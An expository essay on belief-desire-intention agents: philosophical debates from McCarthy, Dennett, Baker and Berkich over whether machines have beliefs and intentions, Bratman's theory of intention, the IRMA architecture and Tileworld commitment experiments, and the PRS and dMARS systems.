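# Belief-desire-intention agents, and whether their plans and intentions are mental states

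## Ascribing beliefs and intentions to machines, 1971 to 1981

A belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent, is a computer program that stores beliefs about its surroundings and goals to pursue, picks a plan from a library that a programmer has written, and keeps a record of each plan it is carrying out. Programmers call those records intentions. Suppose such a program runs a courier robot that must deliver a parcel to room 12 of an office building. The robot has two plans, one using the lift and one using the stairs, and it has just started the lift plan. Does the robot intend to deliver the parcel?

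Between 1971 and 1981, before BDI agents existed, philosophers and computer scientists set out the main positions on whether machines have mental states such as beliefs and intentions. They used two similar words with different meanings. An *intention*, in a person, is the state of being settled on doing something. A courier who intends to take a parcel to room 12 has stopped asking whether to take it. The design of BDI agents comes from Michael Bratman's later account of this state. *Intentionality* is the property of being about something, as the belief that the lift works is about the lift. An intention has intentionality too, since it is about an action, but most states with intentionality are not intentions. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, capitalized "Intentionality" to distinguish it from what someone intends to do.

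The philosopher Colin Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, traces the modern use of the term to Franz Brentano, who noticed that mental states can concern things that do not exist, as when a person wants to ride a unicorn. Roderick Chisholm later looked for a test in the language that people use about the mind. Replacing a name with another name for the same thing can turn a true report of a belief into a false one. If room 12 is the auditor's office, a courier who walks to room 12 also walks to the auditor's office, but a courier who believes that a parcel is for room 12 may have no belief about the auditor. Allen notes that the test is imperfect, because some sentences about numbers and necessity behave the same way but are not about minds.

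A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. *Ascription* is saying that a system believes, wants or intends something, whatever is inside it. Much of the disagreement is about how far ascription is justified when the system has no corresponding representation.

### When an ascription is legitimate

John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted rules for describing machines in mental terms. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that an ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine that it expresses about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair or improve it. So "The robot believes that the lift is working" would be legitimate if it told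 a listener roughly what it would about a human courier, for instance that the robot will head for the lift.

McCarthy chose the thermostat as his test case, partly, he admitted, as a provocation. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no beliefs about the weather or even about whether the heating is on, and it does not believe that it believes anything. McCarthy conceded that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat, but he used it because it is simple enough to show what an ascription involves. The subject-predicate structure of "The room is too cold" belongs to the observer's language, and McCarthy did not assume that the thermostat stores the sentence or has the concept of cold.

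McCarthy argued that even someone who has a program's complete listing may need to talk about its beliefs. The listing does not reveal the program's state at a given moment, and a simulation of the program and its environment might run a billion times too slowly to help. A programmer can often find a fault by first diagnosing a false belief and then looking for the code that causes it. When the upstairs of McCarthy's own house overheated, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, and neither thermostat was mistaken. McCarthy himself said that all these reasons concern the limits of what observers can find out.

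McCarthy also tried to say what makes one set of ascriptions better than another. Let B(s, p) mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. Someone who knows how a particular machine works can write down such a B for it, but McCarthy thought it impossible to define belief by one formula for every machine in every world. He therefore introduced a condition on B itself, β(W, M, B), which holds when B is a good notion of belief for the machine M in the world W. A good B ascribes beliefs that are as consistent as possible and include the obvious consequences of one another. The beliefs should change sensibly as observations come in, and the machine should by and large do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two candidates for B explain the behaviour equally well, McCarthy preferred the one that ascribes fewer beliefs, and for this reason he ascribed none to stones.

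McCarthy was more tentative about intention. He felt tempted to say that a machine intends an action when it believes that it will perform the action and also believes that it could do otherwise. He settled for making this one axiom of a fuller theory, and noted that the philosopher David Armstrong also required a commitment to do the thing one way or another. The courier robot may have met McCarthy's axiom even if it halts for good when the lift breaks down, but it would have to turn to the stairs to show anything like Armstrong's commitment.

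McCarthy was more exact about deliberate action, proposing that a machine's output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. Testing this condition requires a model in which the intention can vary while everything else stays fixed. He gave the example of a function u = f(x, y, z), where f(1, 1, 1) = 3, f(2, 1, 1) = 5, and x, y and z all equal 1. In the model, u would be 5 if x were 2, because x can change alone. The claim could fail in the world, where a change in x might also alter y. Whether the robot's ride in the lift was deliberate therefore depends on a theory of the robot that treats its intention as a separate part that can be varied.

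These conditions make ascriptions open to criticism, which is better than letting people ascribe whatever they like. But they assess the observer's description of the machine. McCarthy saw this difficulty with programs that store sentences and reason from them, as BDI agents roughly do. He hoped that his definition would pick out the sentences the programmer had built into such a program as its beliefs, and wrote that it would be somewhat embarrassing if an entirely different set of beliefs did as well or better.

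### Ascription without a matching internal state

Dennett had come to a similar position eight years before McCarthy by considering how to play chess against a computer. An opponent can try to predict the computer's next move in three ways. From the *physical stance*, the opponent traces the flow of energy through the circuits, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, the opponent follows the program's instructions, assuming that each part works as designed. Dennett reported that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way. That leaves the *intentional stance*, from which the opponent ascribes to the computer information about the board and the goal of winning, works out the most rational move given both, and expects that move.

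Dennett said explicitly that this does not commit anyone to the view that the machine really has beliefs and desires. A critic who dislikes the word "belief" can speak of "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions. The choice of stance is pragmatic, so the same person may take the intentional stance when playing against the computer and the physical stance when repairing it. Dennett did insist that possessing information is more than storing it. A sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English cannot act on the information on his shelves, whereas the chess computer uses the information it has.

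Such a liberal policy allows beliefs to be ascribed to very simple machines. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham observed that a light switch can be coherently described as a cooperative agent, which transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. Michael Wooldridge, in *Agents as Intentional Systems* (1994), part of a survey of research on agents, quotes Shoham's verdict that this description "does not buy us anything", since we understand the switch well enough without it. He also cites formal work which found that even very simple automata can be consistently described this way, so consistency is a weak test. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a more demanding justification, which is that explaining behaviour by beliefs and wants brings out patterns that a chemical explanation would miss. Such an explanation groups together the many different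 movements an animal makes because it wants food and thinks they will provide some.

An ascription can easily pass Bennett's test even when no single item in the machine corresponds to it. In *Brainstorms*, a 1978 collection of essays, Dennett recalled a chess programmer's complaint that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark described the program's play accurately and was useful to its opponents, who could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet the program contained no rule or stored sentence about bringing the queen out early. The habit emerged from several parts working together, each of which did something else.

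McCarthy accepted ascriptions of this sort. In his notes on the book, *Comments on Brainstorms* (1981), he even dropped Dennett's assumption that the machine will choose the most rational move, because an opponent who knows that a program values rooks no more highly than knights can use that defect to predict its moves. But in 1979 he had distinguished believing a law of logic from merely using it, and he thought the chess programs of the day had beliefs about particular positions and almost none about chess in general. The distinction bears on a program that merely brings its queen out early, which cannot consult, doubt or replace that policy because it has no representation of it.

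Other philosophers took beliefs and desires to be internal items. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes their usual metaphor of a "belief box". On this view, to believe something is to have an inner sentence that plays the computational role of a belief, while sentences in the "desire box" play a different role. Someone with this view would search the chess program, find no sentence about the queen and deny that the program had the desire, however well ascribing it predicted the program's moves.

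The disagreement is harder to see with the courier robot, because its program contains a record that programmers call an intention. "It intends to deliver the parcel" could describe the pattern in the robot's movements, in which case it might also be true of a robot with no such record. The sentence could also describe the record itself. Then one has to ask whether the record represents the delivery, since the programmers' name for it doesn't prove that it is an intention.

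### Borrowed meaning and the first person

If the robot's memory does hold a symbol for room 12, something must make it a symbol for that room and not another. A road sign is about a town only because people use it that way, which philosophers call *derived intentionality*. A state has *original intentionality* if it is about something without getting its meaning from a designer or user. John Searle argued in 1980 that computers have at most the derived kind. In Allen's summary of the argument, a program could pass the Turing test, conversing so well that a judge took it for a person, and still understand nothing. Talk of its beliefs would then be a metaphor that depends on its users' intentionality. Allen finds Searle's notion of understanding unclear. He also reports that Dennett, by 1987, denied that even people have original intentionality, because what human states are about depends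 on their evolutionary function, with the body serving as a survival machine for its genes. If Dennett is right, the robot and the human courier both have only derived intentionality.

Lynne Rudder Baker, a philosopher then at Middlebury College, put the obstacle somewhere else. For the sake of argument, Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, allowed machines internal states with propositional content, so that a computer could in a weak sense think that the lift is working. It still could not intend anything, she argued, and so could not act:

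1. An agent must be able to formulate intentions.
2. To formulate intentions, an entity must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.

It follows that machines are not agents. Baker took agency and intention to be connected by definition, and added that an agent need not put its intentions into words. She took her view of intention from Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, thoughts such as "I shall do A". Unlike a prediction about oneself, such a thought links the thinker to the action in a practical way that helps to bring the action about. The "I" is essential to the thought. If Jones intends to go home, he must connect going home with himself as himself, not just with a man who happens to be Jones.

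Baker used a story to argue that the first-person perspective is irreducible. Kidnappers hit J. Johnson, a New York millionaire, on the head and leave him by a road in Vermont. He loses his memory, ends up on a sheep farm and reads in the newspaper about the missing J. Johnson. He now believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Later he wins the state lottery and reads that the Johnson empire has collapsed, so he comes to believe that he himself is wealthy, but no longer that J. Johnson is. He can hold either belief without the other, so no description of Johnson by name or by his properties can replace his thought "I am wealthy". Oedipus was in the same position when he demanded that someone find the killer of Laius, not knowing that he himself was the killer.

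Baker offered several reasons for denying this first-person perspective to machines. A computer can print "I am in state S", but this no more shows that it has such a perspective than the label "Don't drink me" shows that a bottle of poison has one. When Smith complains of heartburn, she may in fact be having a mild heart attack, but she cannot be wrong about whose complaint it is. A computer could answer every question about "I" with facts about a different computer. Baker argued that a programmer could not supply the missing perspective, because a program applies rules to information, and no rule leads from facts about a person to that person's recognition "this is me". Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at one, but he did not conclude that he had killed Laius. Baker inferred that describing a computer never requires the special "he himself"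 that Johnson's case calls for, any more than describing a self-defrosting refrigerator does.

That inference is open to doubt. The building's control system might announce that courier 3 has a failing battery. The robot is courier 3, but its program files the message under that name, leaves the robot's own battery reading unchanged and keeps driving. The robot now has information about courier 3 that it does not apply to itself, and to explain the fault an engineer needs a distinction much like the one between "J. Johnson is wealthy" and "I am wealthy". Baker could reply that a difference in how a program uses information is not yet a point of view, but her argument would then rest on consciousness and get little support from the behaviour of pronouns.

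### Intending without the thought "I shall"

In *Machine Intentions*, Don Berkich (2018) disputes the premise that forming an intention requires an irreducible first-person perspective, which he traces to Baker's reliance on Castañeda. He sets aside the question of consciousness, and thinks it would be "daft" at present for anyone who builds robots to credit them with conscious experience. On Donald Davidson's account, an agent does A with the intention of doing B if it has a favourable attitude towards doing B and believes that by doing A it will do B, and if the attitude and the belief cause the action in the right way. The account includes no thought of the form "I shall do A".

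The words "in the right way" exclude luck. Suppose Smith wants to fly to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. A hijacker then diverts it to England. Smith's desire and belief caused him to board, but he reached England by accident. The courier robot would meet Davidson's conditions if it had a favourable attitude towards delivering the parcel and a belief that taking the lift would achieve this, and if the two together caused it, in the normal way, to enter the lift.

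Baker's obvious reply is that the agent's belief is about itself, that *it* will deliver the parcel by taking the lift, so the belief seems to require a first-person perspective after all. Berkich answers that an agent can believe this of itself without thinking of itself as "I". It needs only a representation that in fact stands for it, which demands much less than self-consciousness. He adds that the stronger requirement is wrong for people too, since a caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger would lose precious seconds if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing.

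Baker's later work supports Berkich's argument. In 2011 and 2013 she distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one that infants and many animals share. A dog, for example, digs up a bone by reasoning from where it stands, without any concept of itself. She had drawn an early version of this distinction in 1981, when she allowed that dogs do things intentionally in a lesser sense. Berkich, not Baker, extends the rudimentary perspective to robots, though Baker had argued in 2008 that having a maker and a purpose does not make artefacts less real than natural objects.

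Berkich also finds her picture of programming too narrow. It would suit a toy car that follows the notches on a plastic disk, where the programmer fixes everything in advance. The Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity* received their destinations from mission control, but they built their own maps and chose routes around obstacles using information no programmer had supplied. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort".

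His reply succeeds against the claim that nothing can intend without thinking "I shall", but it gives less support to the claim that the rovers or the courier robot do intend. Davidson's conditions mention beliefs and favourable attitudes, and Berkich concedes that it takes further argument to show that a computer can have such states at all. Davidson himself denied that even animals have beliefs, because they lack language. His conditions also require more than the intentional stance provides, since the belief and the attitude have to cause the action. Dennett's chess program has no separate desire about the queen that could cause its moves, so anyone who defends the robot with Davidson's account must look for the causes inside it. Even if they find such causes, the account, as Berkich uses it, covers only the action under way. It does not cover the time before the robot moves, when it has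 adopted the plan to use the lift and stopped considering the stairs. Bratman took being settled in this way to be distinctive of intention.

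## Bratman's theory of intention and the first architecture built on it, 1984 to 1991

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, built his theory around intentions for the future, such as a courier's intention at nine o'clock to deliver a parcel at eleven. He opposed a common approach that *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) calls the desire-belief model. This model explains intentional action by the agent's desires and beliefs, and it reduces an intention to a combination of certain desires and beliefs.

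The philosopher Robert Audi had proposed a clear version in 1973. Mintoff notes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* that it implies that a person who adopts an intention to mow a lawn comes to want to mow it more than anything else. But a courier may want most of all to go home early, and may expect from experience that she will, while still debating whether to go because a parcel remains undelivered. She has the strongest desire and the belief, but she does not yet intend to go because she has not settled the question.

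Conversely, a courier who faces two identical lifts can settle on the left one and intend to take it without wanting to take it more than the right one. Philosophers call these Buridan cases, after the ass that starved between two equal piles of hay. Tolvanen's survey of the debate, *Intentions in tension* (2019), discusses them among Bratman's arguments against reduction.

### What an intention does in a person's reasoning

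In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treated intentions as parts of larger plans and described them by the roles they play in reasoning. Suppose a courier decides at nine o'clock to deliver a parcel to room 12 at eleven.

Her decision settles whether to deliver the parcel, and unless something intervenes, she will set off in time. A desire doesn't control what she does in this way, since she could want all morning to deliver the parcel and then do something else.

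The decision also gives her a problem of means and ends, because she now has to work out how to reach room 12 by eleven. A mere wish to deliver the parcel would not require this. Her plan can stay partial at first, so she can leave the choice between lift and stairs until she arrives at the building. But by the time she has to act, she must have filled in enough of the plan to carry it out.

If a friend then suggests coffee across town at eleven, she declines without weighing the coffee against the delivery, because her intention has ruled out the conflicting option. She could sensibly want to do both, but it would be a mistake to intend both while knowing that they clash.

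Her intention also resists reconsideration. When it starts to drizzle at ten, she does not reconsider, although she would if she heard the office had closed for the day. Because her plan is stable, she can base other plans on it, such as collecting a letter from room 14 just after eleven.

Defenders of the desire-belief model have tried to recover these roles from desires and beliefs alone. They can enlarge the compound of desires and beliefs, for instance by adding a desire not to reopen the question. In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu denies that the model is defeated by three facts Bratman had used against it: intentions control conduct, they have inertia, and they feed into further reasoning. Tolvanen holds that a reduction succeeds if it can account for human action using the concepts of belief and desire in place of intention. An enlarged compound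 might meet that standard, but only if it filled every role that Bratman assigned to intentions.

What intentions are ultimately made of matters little to someone designing a program. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani points out that desires and intentions plausibly play different roles in such a design, which justifies making intentions a separate part of it.

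### The IRMA architecture, step by step

Bratman worked out such a design with David Israel and Martha Pollack, two artificial intelligence researchers at SRI International, a research institute in California. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) specified the architecture, which later became known as IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. The three wanted to close a gap between decision theory and AI planning. Decision theory explained how to choose among options but took the options as given. Planning programs could work out the steps to a goal, but they typically assumed that the world would not change in the meantime.

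An IRMA agent stores its beliefs, desires, plan library and intentions separately. The plan library holds recipes, which amount to beliefs about which actions achieve which effects under which conditions. The store of intentions holds only the plans the agent has adopted. Suppose the courier robot runs on this architecture and has adopted a plan to deliver the parcel to room 12 by eleven, but has not yet chosen a route.

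1. The *means-end reasoner* looks for ways to complete the unfinished plan. It finds the lift recipe and the stairs recipe in the library and proposes both. It can run at any time, but it must run before the plan becomes too incomplete to carry out.
2. The *opportunity analyser* proposes options in response to changes in the surroundings, even if they serve no existing plan. When the robot passes a free charging point, this component proposes recharging there until noon. It also proposes ways to avoid unexpected threats.
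3. The *compatibility filter* checks each option against the plans that the robot has adopted. Both routes pass, but recharging until noon fails because the robot cannot do that and deliver the parcel by eleven.
4. The *filter override* works in parallel with the compatibility filter. It contains conditions under which the robot should consider an option despite a conflict. If an almost empty battery is one of them, recharging goes forward after all, and the delivery plan comes up for reconsideration.
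5. *Deliberation* weighs the options that remain and produces intentions, which become part of the robot's plans. After an override, deliberation may still favour the old plan.

Suppose the robot chooses the lift and then finds it out of order. It drops that part of the plan, which leaves the larger plan to deliver the parcel incomplete again, so the means-end reasoner proposes the stairs. The robot shows something like the commitment Armstrong required, to do the thing one way or another. It can do this because it stores the end separately from the means.

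Bratman and colleagues argued that an agent needs this arrangement because reasoning takes time, and the world may change in the meantime, making the assumptions behind the reasoning false. Suppose twelve new options reach the robot every minute and weighing each one takes ten seconds. The robot would need two minutes of deliberation for every minute that passed. If it first checks each option for conflicts, which takes a tenth of a second, and only two options pass, it spends about 21 seconds of each minute on checking and weighing combined.

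The filter saves computation only if checking options takes much less computation than weighing them. The three researchers suggested that the filter could test only whether two activities overlap improperly in time and space, for which fast algorithms exist. They also accepted that the filter might let through some conflicting options and block some compatible ones. Their paper gave a high-level specification and left several procedures, including the override, for others to design.

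### When to reconsider a plan

The override is difficult to design because reconsidering takes time and effort even when it leads to a better plan. Bratman and colleagues illustrated this with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie plans to fix a dead display by replacing its picture tube, and brings a new tube along. They called the agent *cautious* when a conflicting option triggers the override and *bold* when it does not. Each policy works in some of their six scenarios and fails in others.

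| What Rosie finds | Does she reconsider? | Result of deliberation, actual or hypothetical | Does the policy pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes | Turn it up, which is far cheaper | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair it, which is slightly better | No, the weighing costs more than it gains |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Replace it, as planned | No |
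| There is a spare tube on site, worse than hers | No | Keep to her own tube | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them is easy | No | Use the spare | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would displace important work | No | Use the spare | Yes |

No override could avoid every failure in the table. If an override fired exactly when reconsidering would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could switch plans each time it fired, without deliberating. A designer therefore has to choose which mistakes to risk. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever she finds an alternative to using one, although this will sometimes waste her time. She should ignore spare tubes if one is much like another, even though she will occasionally miss a better one.

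Cariani uses the same reasoning to assess later proposals for the override. The override has to take less computation than deliberation, so it can only be an imperfect guide to what the agent would decide by deliberating. A rule that reopens the question after a fixed number of steps takes little computation, but it applies whether or not anything relevant has changed. A rule that compares the overall desirability of the two options repeats much of the work of deliberation. Other researchers treat the override as reasoning about whether to reason. Cariani objects that in one leading model of this kind the agent merely compares a few rough features of its surroundings.

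His own proposal uses what he calls *known determinants* of desirability. These are the factors that make an option more or less desirable and that the agent can assess at almost no cost. Let dᵢ(x) be the value of option x on factor i, and let τᵢ be a threshold for that factor. The override fires if, for at least one known factor,

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current option) > τᵢ.

Suppose the courier robot can read each parcel's urgency, from 1 to 5, on its label, and the threshold for urgency is 2. It is carrying a parcel of urgency 1 when one of urgency 4 arrives at a more distant desk. The difference of 3 exceeds the threshold, so the override fires. The robot then deliberates, taking the extra distance into account, and may still choose the first parcel.

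Cariani compares a new option only with the option that the agent has already chosen in answer to the same question, here "Which parcel should I deliver next?". Options that raise a new question have to wait for ordinary deliberation. The override therefore needs little computation, but which options it considers depends on how the designer divides up the questions. When a fire alarm sounds, the override will consider leaving the building only if that counts as an answer to a question that the robot's plan has already settled, such as where to go next. The designer must also set a threshold for every factor. Cariani applies the rule to an example by hand and calls for simulations to compare it with its rivals.

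### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

Bratman held that we can judge habits of reconsidering by their overall consequences, and then judge a particular failure to reconsider by whether it comes from a good habit. He restricted this standard for reflective people. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he conjectured that an unrestricted version may be more appropriate for designing a planning program with limited resources. Researchers can apply the unrestricted version in simulations by running the same agent thousands of times with different habits.

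*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated world built for such tests. A single agent moves around a square grid with obstacles and pushes tiles into holes. Each hole is worth a certain number of points and disappears when the agent fills it, and new holes appear over time. The task is an abstract version of the courier robot's job of delivering messages in an office.

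Their agent followed the IRMA design. In the more sophisticated of two versions, it deliberated by estimating the value of each hole h as

LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + Σ 2·dist(h, tᵢ)),

where dist(a, h) is the distance from the agent to the hole and the sum runs over the tiles t₁, …, tₙ needed to fill it. The override used a simpler test and fired when the new hole was worth more than v points above the current one, where v is a number that the experimenter sets.

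Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 6 points that is 4 steps away and needs one tile, which lies 1 step from the hole. The value of this hole is 6 / (4 + 2) = 1. A hole worth 8 points now appears 10 steps away, and its nearest tile lies 3 steps from it, so its value is 8 / (10 + 6) = 0.5. If v is 1, the override fires because the difference in points, 8 − 6 = 2, exceeds v, and the agent deliberates but keeps its original target. If v is 3, the override does not fire, and the agent saves the time it would have spent deliberating.

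In such a simple world, however, filtering could save little time. Pollack and Ringuette themselves observed that a separate filtering step may be redundant if deliberation is extremely simple.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff varied how often an agent reconsidered in a simplified Tileworld. Cariani describes three policies. The cautious agent deliberated again at every clock tick, an intermediate agent did so after a fixed number of ticks, and the bold agent waited until it had achieved its current goal. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering, while cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

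Michael Georgeff later gave a slightly different account of the experiment in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a panel discussion he published with Barney Pell and colleagues. He plotted the robot's efficiency in collecting points against the speed at which the points changed. He compared a cautious agent, which replanned at every change, with one he called bold, which kept to its plans but replanned at "crucial" times. He said that a program that never reconsidered would beat the cautious agent in a slow world but quickly fall behind it in a fast one, which fits what Cariani says about bold agents. Georgeff concluded that an agent needs both commitment and the ability to reconsider at the right moments.

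Pollack repeated the test a few years later with IRMA's own filter in a richer Tileworld. Agents now had to keep themselves supplied with fuel, could stockpile tiles, and earned more points for tiles that matched the shape of a hole, so they had more to deliberate about. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports an experiment that combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change. The least committed agent interrupted its actions to weigh every change it perceived, and the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its current plan. Each combination ran 51 times, for a total of 7,854 runs. Each run lasted 80,000 ticks, a tick being the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance. Pollack measured effectiveness by the agent's normalised score.

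Agents with stronger commitment tended to be more effective, though beyond a certain point extra commitment brought no further improvement. Pollack compared the most and least committed agents with a t-test, which measures the size of a difference against the variation between runs. The t value rose from 1.12 at the slowest rate of change, 1, to 7.00 at a rate of 20, then fell to 0.71 at the fastest rate, 60. The difference was statistically significant at every rate tested except the slowest and the fastest. Pollack called the difference "not enormous". Her graphs plot effectiveness on a scale that runs to about 0.65, and the gap between the two agents on a scale that runs to about 0.11.

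She explained that in a slow world few options arrive and the agent usually has time to consider them, so filtering saves little. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by deliberating and gains more from commitment. In a very fast world, it completes only a small share of the possible tasks and loses more with each good opportunity it filters out.

Commitment never did harm in Pollack's experiment, but Cariani reports that Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents did better than their bold ones in very fast worlds. The difference may come from the override, which let Pollack's committed agents respond to important options, while the bold agents Cariani describes carried on. Pollack acknowledged that the Tileworld is highly artificial and that she had traded realism for control. The exact rates at which commitment helps are therefore unlikely to carry over to a real office, though she expected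 the same competing influences in other settings.

### Commitment and content

Rao and Georgeff (1995) cited Bratman's book and Kinny and Georgeff's experiment for the claim that beliefs, desires and intentions determine a system's behaviour and are critical when deliberation has limited resources. The Tileworld tests do show that stored commitment changes behaviour, since the agent's scores changed when the experimenters varied the strength of its commitment and held the rest of the agent fixed. McCarthy's test of deliberate action similarly called for a model in which the intention can vary by itself. The stored plan is thus a working part of the program, unlike the chess program's supposed desire to get its queen out early.

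But this kind of commitment does not require the plan to be about anything for the agent. Once a washing machine has started, it keeps to its programme, locks its door and does not respond to most of its buttons. An engineer could vary how easily people can interrupt it, count the loads it finishes in a day, and find that, when people try to interrupt it at certain rates, it finishes more loads if it is harder to interrupt. This would not be evidence that the machine's timer represents clean shirts. Georgeff's description of an intention in the panel discussion requires little more than the washing machine has, since he allowed that intentions may simply be executing threads, which are running strands of a program that can respond to interruptions.

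The Tileworld is also a poor test for representation. A representation can be wrong, but Cariani notes that in the basic Tileworld the agent always knows the value and position of every hole. A bold agent might still head for a hole that has disappeared. An observer could call this a mistake, but it would appear in the results only as lost points, whether or not anything in the agent registered it.

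IRMA, as Bratman and colleagues specified it, requires more than these experiments measured. To complete a plan, the means-end reasoner must match a description of the end against the effects of recipes in the library, and the compatibility filter must check whether two plans can both succeed. A plan to deliver to room 12 must therefore lead to different subplans from a plan to deliver to room 21. The washing machine's timer has no comparable structure. But the designer still chose the symbols and their meanings, so this structure does not by itself give the symbols original intentionality.

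Not every BDI program has this structure. In the same panel discussion, Pollack distinguished the use of beliefs, desires and intentions in programming from what she called "Bratman's Claim", that rational agents focus their reasoning on the intentions they have adopted and tend to bypass options that conflict with them. In the Procedural Reasoning System, the best-known BDI software of the period, the programmer decides whether an agent reasons this way. A record labelled an intention in the software may therefore play only some of the roles that Bratman described.

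## How a BDI program activates a plan, 1987 to 1998

Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) at SRI International, where Israel and Pollack helped design IRMA. Most planning programs of the time worked out a whole course of action before taking the first step. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) objected that an agent often learns how to reach a goal only on the way there, as a driver heading for the airport learns at each junction which lane to take. They also wanted the system to have a large stock of ready-made procedures, since many plans come from instruction or training rather than from first principles.

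### PRS on the robot Flakey

Georgeff and Lansky tested PRS on Flakey, a mobile robot at SRI that played an astronaut's assistant on a space station. In their scenario, an astronaut asks for a wrench, and the robot works out where it is, plans a route and sets off. If a warning light for one of the station's jets comes on, the robot stops, diagnoses the fault and then resumes fetching the wrench.

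PRS keeps its current beliefs in a database and its current goals on a stack. Each goal describes behaviour over a stretch of time. For any statement p, `(! p)` means behaviour that ends with p true, `(? p)` means a successful test of p, and `(# p)` means keeping p true throughout. The ready-made procedures are called "knowledge areas" for historical reasons. Each has an invocation condition, which states when the procedure is useful, and a body, which is a network of subgoals. An interpreter compares the invocation conditions with the current goals and beliefs, chooses a procedure that fits, and places it on a second stack, the process stack.

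Flakey's procedure for going to a room had it announce that it was planning its path, work out a route, leave the room it was in and follow the route. The route might be to go to the end of the corridor, turn right, and go to the third room on the left. Flakey stored the route in its database, which held its beliefs, and other procedures turned each leg into subgoals. Both the route and the procedure Flakey was executing could therefore be called its plan. The route was a description of a path through the building, while the procedure was on the process stack, which Georgeff and Lansky said "can be viewed as" the system's current intentions.

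Elsewhere in the same paper they went further and called the system "endowed with the psychological attitudes of belief, desire, and intention", because PRS represents these attitudes explicitly and can reason about them. The expression `(goal g)`, for example, is true when g is one of the system's current goals. Some procedures use such expressions to choose between other procedures, rank conflicting tasks or decide how much time is left for reasoning. This supports the label "goal" better than a programmer's choice of words could, because the program contains expressions for its own goals and its behaviour depends on them.

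Georgeff and Lansky ascribed some goals to Flakey that had no such expression. They wrote that a goal such as "avoid obstacles" or "remain safe" was implicit in the way the procedures for dealing with obstacles started whenever certain facts entered the database. Like the chess program's desire to get its queen out early, such a goal describes what several procedures achieve together.

Flakey completed much of the scenario. It planned a path, left the room, followed corridors and corners to its destination, and stopped when something completely blocked its way. When someone at a keyboard simulated a jet fault, the robot interrupted its journey and ran diagnostic procedures from NASA's space shuttle. Georgeff and Lansky credited its success mainly to partial planning, quick reactions, the stock of procedures and the system's ability to reason about itself. The demonstration is good evidence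 that this combination worked, but we can infer little from it about what each feature contributed, because they reported no runs with any of the features removed.

### The data structures of dMARS

PRS began as an experimental program in the language LISP and grew into an industrial system in C++, the distributed Multi-Agent Reasoning System, or dMARS. Engineers applied systems of this family to fault diagnosis on the space shuttle, air traffic management and the control of business processes. An exact account of how dMARS runs comes from d'Inverno, Kinny and colleagues (1998), in *A Formal Specification of dMARS*. They describe four data structures:

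- *Beliefs* are simple facts such as `working(lift)`, or denials of such facts. They may be incomplete or false.
- *Goals* are tasks. The agent may have to achieve something or to find out whether something is true.
- The *plan library* holds the recipes that the programmer has written.
- *Intentions* are stacks of plans that the agent has adopted and not yet finished.

An interpreter links the four. It puts every change the agent detects, in the world or in its own state, on an *event queue* and uses these events to pick plans from the library.

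In d'Inverno and colleagues' specification of dMARS, only an agent's beliefs, intentions and event queue can change while it runs. The plan library stays fixed. Goals have no store of their own and occur only as events waiting in the queue or as parts of plans, so an engineer who wanted to find a dMARS agent's goals would have to look through its queue and its intentions.

A dMARS plan has up to six parts. The *trigger* is the kind of event that calls for the plan, which may be a new belief, the loss of a belief, a message or a new goal. The *context* is a condition that must follow from the agent's beliefs before the plan can start. The *body* is a branching structure of actions and subgoals. A *maintenance condition* must stay true while the plan runs. The last two parts are lists of beliefs to add or remove, one for when the plan succeeds and one for when it fails. A programmer could use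 the success list to make the courier robot believe that it is at room 12 whenever it completes its lift plan, even if it has left the lift on the wrong floor.

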